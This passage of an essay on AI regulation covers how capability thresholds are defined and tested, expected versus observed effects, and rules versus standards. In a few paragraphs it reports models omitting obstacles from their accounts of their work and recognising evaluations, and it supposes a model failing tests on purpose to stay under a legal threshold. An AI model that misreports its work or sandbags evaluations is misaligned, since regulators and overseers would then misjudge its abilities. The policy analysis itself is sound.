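Each definition requires different evidence. Officials can apply the EU definition by comparing test scores. Anthropic's definition requires experiments on how much the model helps people who are not experts. California's definition is the closest to what lawmakers care about but the hardest to measure, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause such harm and how well everyone else is protected. SB 53 still covers a developer that underestimates the risk, because coverage depends on compute and revenue, but the developer's safety plans may be inadequate.

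### The same model can get different scores

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Those conditions matter most for general-purpose models, for reasons Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). An evaluator can test a tool built only to predict loan defaults by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. Because a language model has no single task, evaluators give it sample problems that often do not resemble real work, and its results change with prompting and fine-tuning.

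Suppose a law covers any model that can find at least 50 of 100 flaws planted in a piece of software. A model might find 15 from a plain prompt, 30 from a prompt written by a security expert, 48 if it can also run the code, and 62 with ten times as much computation per flaw. Whether the law covers the model depends on the test conditions, since only the last result meets the threshold.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, but that extra instructions substantially reduced the problem. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. It specified that the model was running at high effort, which readers need to know to compare the score fairly with another model's.

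The software around a model can also affect its output. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the app had drawn the material out of the model.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. This does not show that it deliberately did worse. But if the model in the example recognised a third of the tasks as tests and deliberately failed them, it would find about 41 flaws instead of 62, and the law would not cover it.

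A law could reduce the uncertainty by using the best score that a skilled tester can get within, say, two weeks and a $50,000 budget. This would judge a model by what it could do with limited effort, as the Supreme Court judged gun kits. It would not fully solve the problem of a model that performs below its ability during testing, because the tester may not notice.

### Expected and observed effects

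Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

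Some acceleration had already been observed. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. By Anthropic's account, however, a threshold based only on observed effects would not yet have applied.

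A law would have to choose between these readings. Waiting for observed effects gives firmer evidence, but the precautions may come too late, since a company needs time to improve its security. Counting expected effects allows more time, but the result depends on a forecast. Anthropic chose to apply its own threshold early, but a company that faced heavy duties or fines would have a reason to predict slow progress, and it would be hard to prove that it did not believe its own forecast.

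Expected effects also need a limit, or almost any developer might eventually meet the threshold. The Federal Communications Commission's reading of an autodialer's "capacity" failed for lack of a workable limit, even though it concerned devices that already existed. A law could apply when an independent evaluator judges that the pace of research will more likely than not double within six months. The evaluator would need access to confidential data, and the public might be unable to check the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

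### Regulating companies, uses or harms

Lawmakers can avoid some of these definitions by regulating companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and suggested spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Bank supervisors similarly look at a whole bank, not just at each loan. A company's security and its internal use of unreleased models affect everything it develops. Under this approach, a company also cannot escape the rules by training a model with slightly less computation. But a small company could build a dangerous model by modifying someone else's, and a large one might avoid the trigger by dividing its research among affiliates unless the law counts them together.

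Wang and colleagues prefer rules about how models are used. They argue that the uses of a general-purpose model have only technical features in common, such as the model's size, and that these features are poor guides to harm. Rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". By contrast, a rule against discrimination in lending can apply whether the bank uses a language model, a logistic regression or a loan officer, so nobody has to decide whether the bank's method counts as AI.

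Use-based rules work less well when the danger comes from a use that nobody would register, such as making a weapon, or from a model that its developer has not released. They can also be easy to avoid if they depend on how companies describe their own decisions, as the New York law shows. A rule covering every tool that scores candidates would be harder for employers to avoid, but it would also cover tools that hardly influence hiring decisions.

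Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that most new technologies need no special law. Existing law provides remedies for negligence, fraud and broken contracts, whatever technology is involved. If a chatbot defames someone, for example, a court can apply defamation law without defining a chatbot. He thinks lawmakers have repeatedly overreacted to inventions, from the printing press to video games, and that they cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it. Large companies also have the most influence over such rules, and those rules may then protect them from competitors.

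This approach avoids errors from defining a technology too early, but judges still have to understand the technology when a case depends on how it works. They can also be slow to abandon a bad rule. The Supreme Court took 39 years to drop the idea that a search requires physical entry. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt, which is acceptable for a defamatory answer but not for an epidemic, because the damage could cost far more than any developer could pay.

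### When is a precise rule worth writing?

"Run these tests before release" is a precise rule, while "take reasonable care" is a broad standard. The law professor Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule makes more sense the more often people have to apply it.

Suppose lawmakers would spend $2 million working out which safety tests a rule should require. Under a standard, each company would instead spend $200,000 working out what reasonable care means. With five companies, the standard costs $1 million in total and is cheaper than the rule. With 1,000 companies, it costs $200 million, and the rule is much cheaper, even if lawmakers have to rewrite it every year.

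On cost alone, this favours standards for the few companies that train the largest models, whose methods change quickly, and precise rules for the many employers that use hiring tools. New York did roughly the opposite for hiring. Its law sets precise requirements for the audit but leaves each employer to decide whether it needs one.

SB 53 combines numerical thresholds with a duty on the larger developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Officials can easily check whether a developer has a framework, but the law gives them few fixed criteria for judging its quality.
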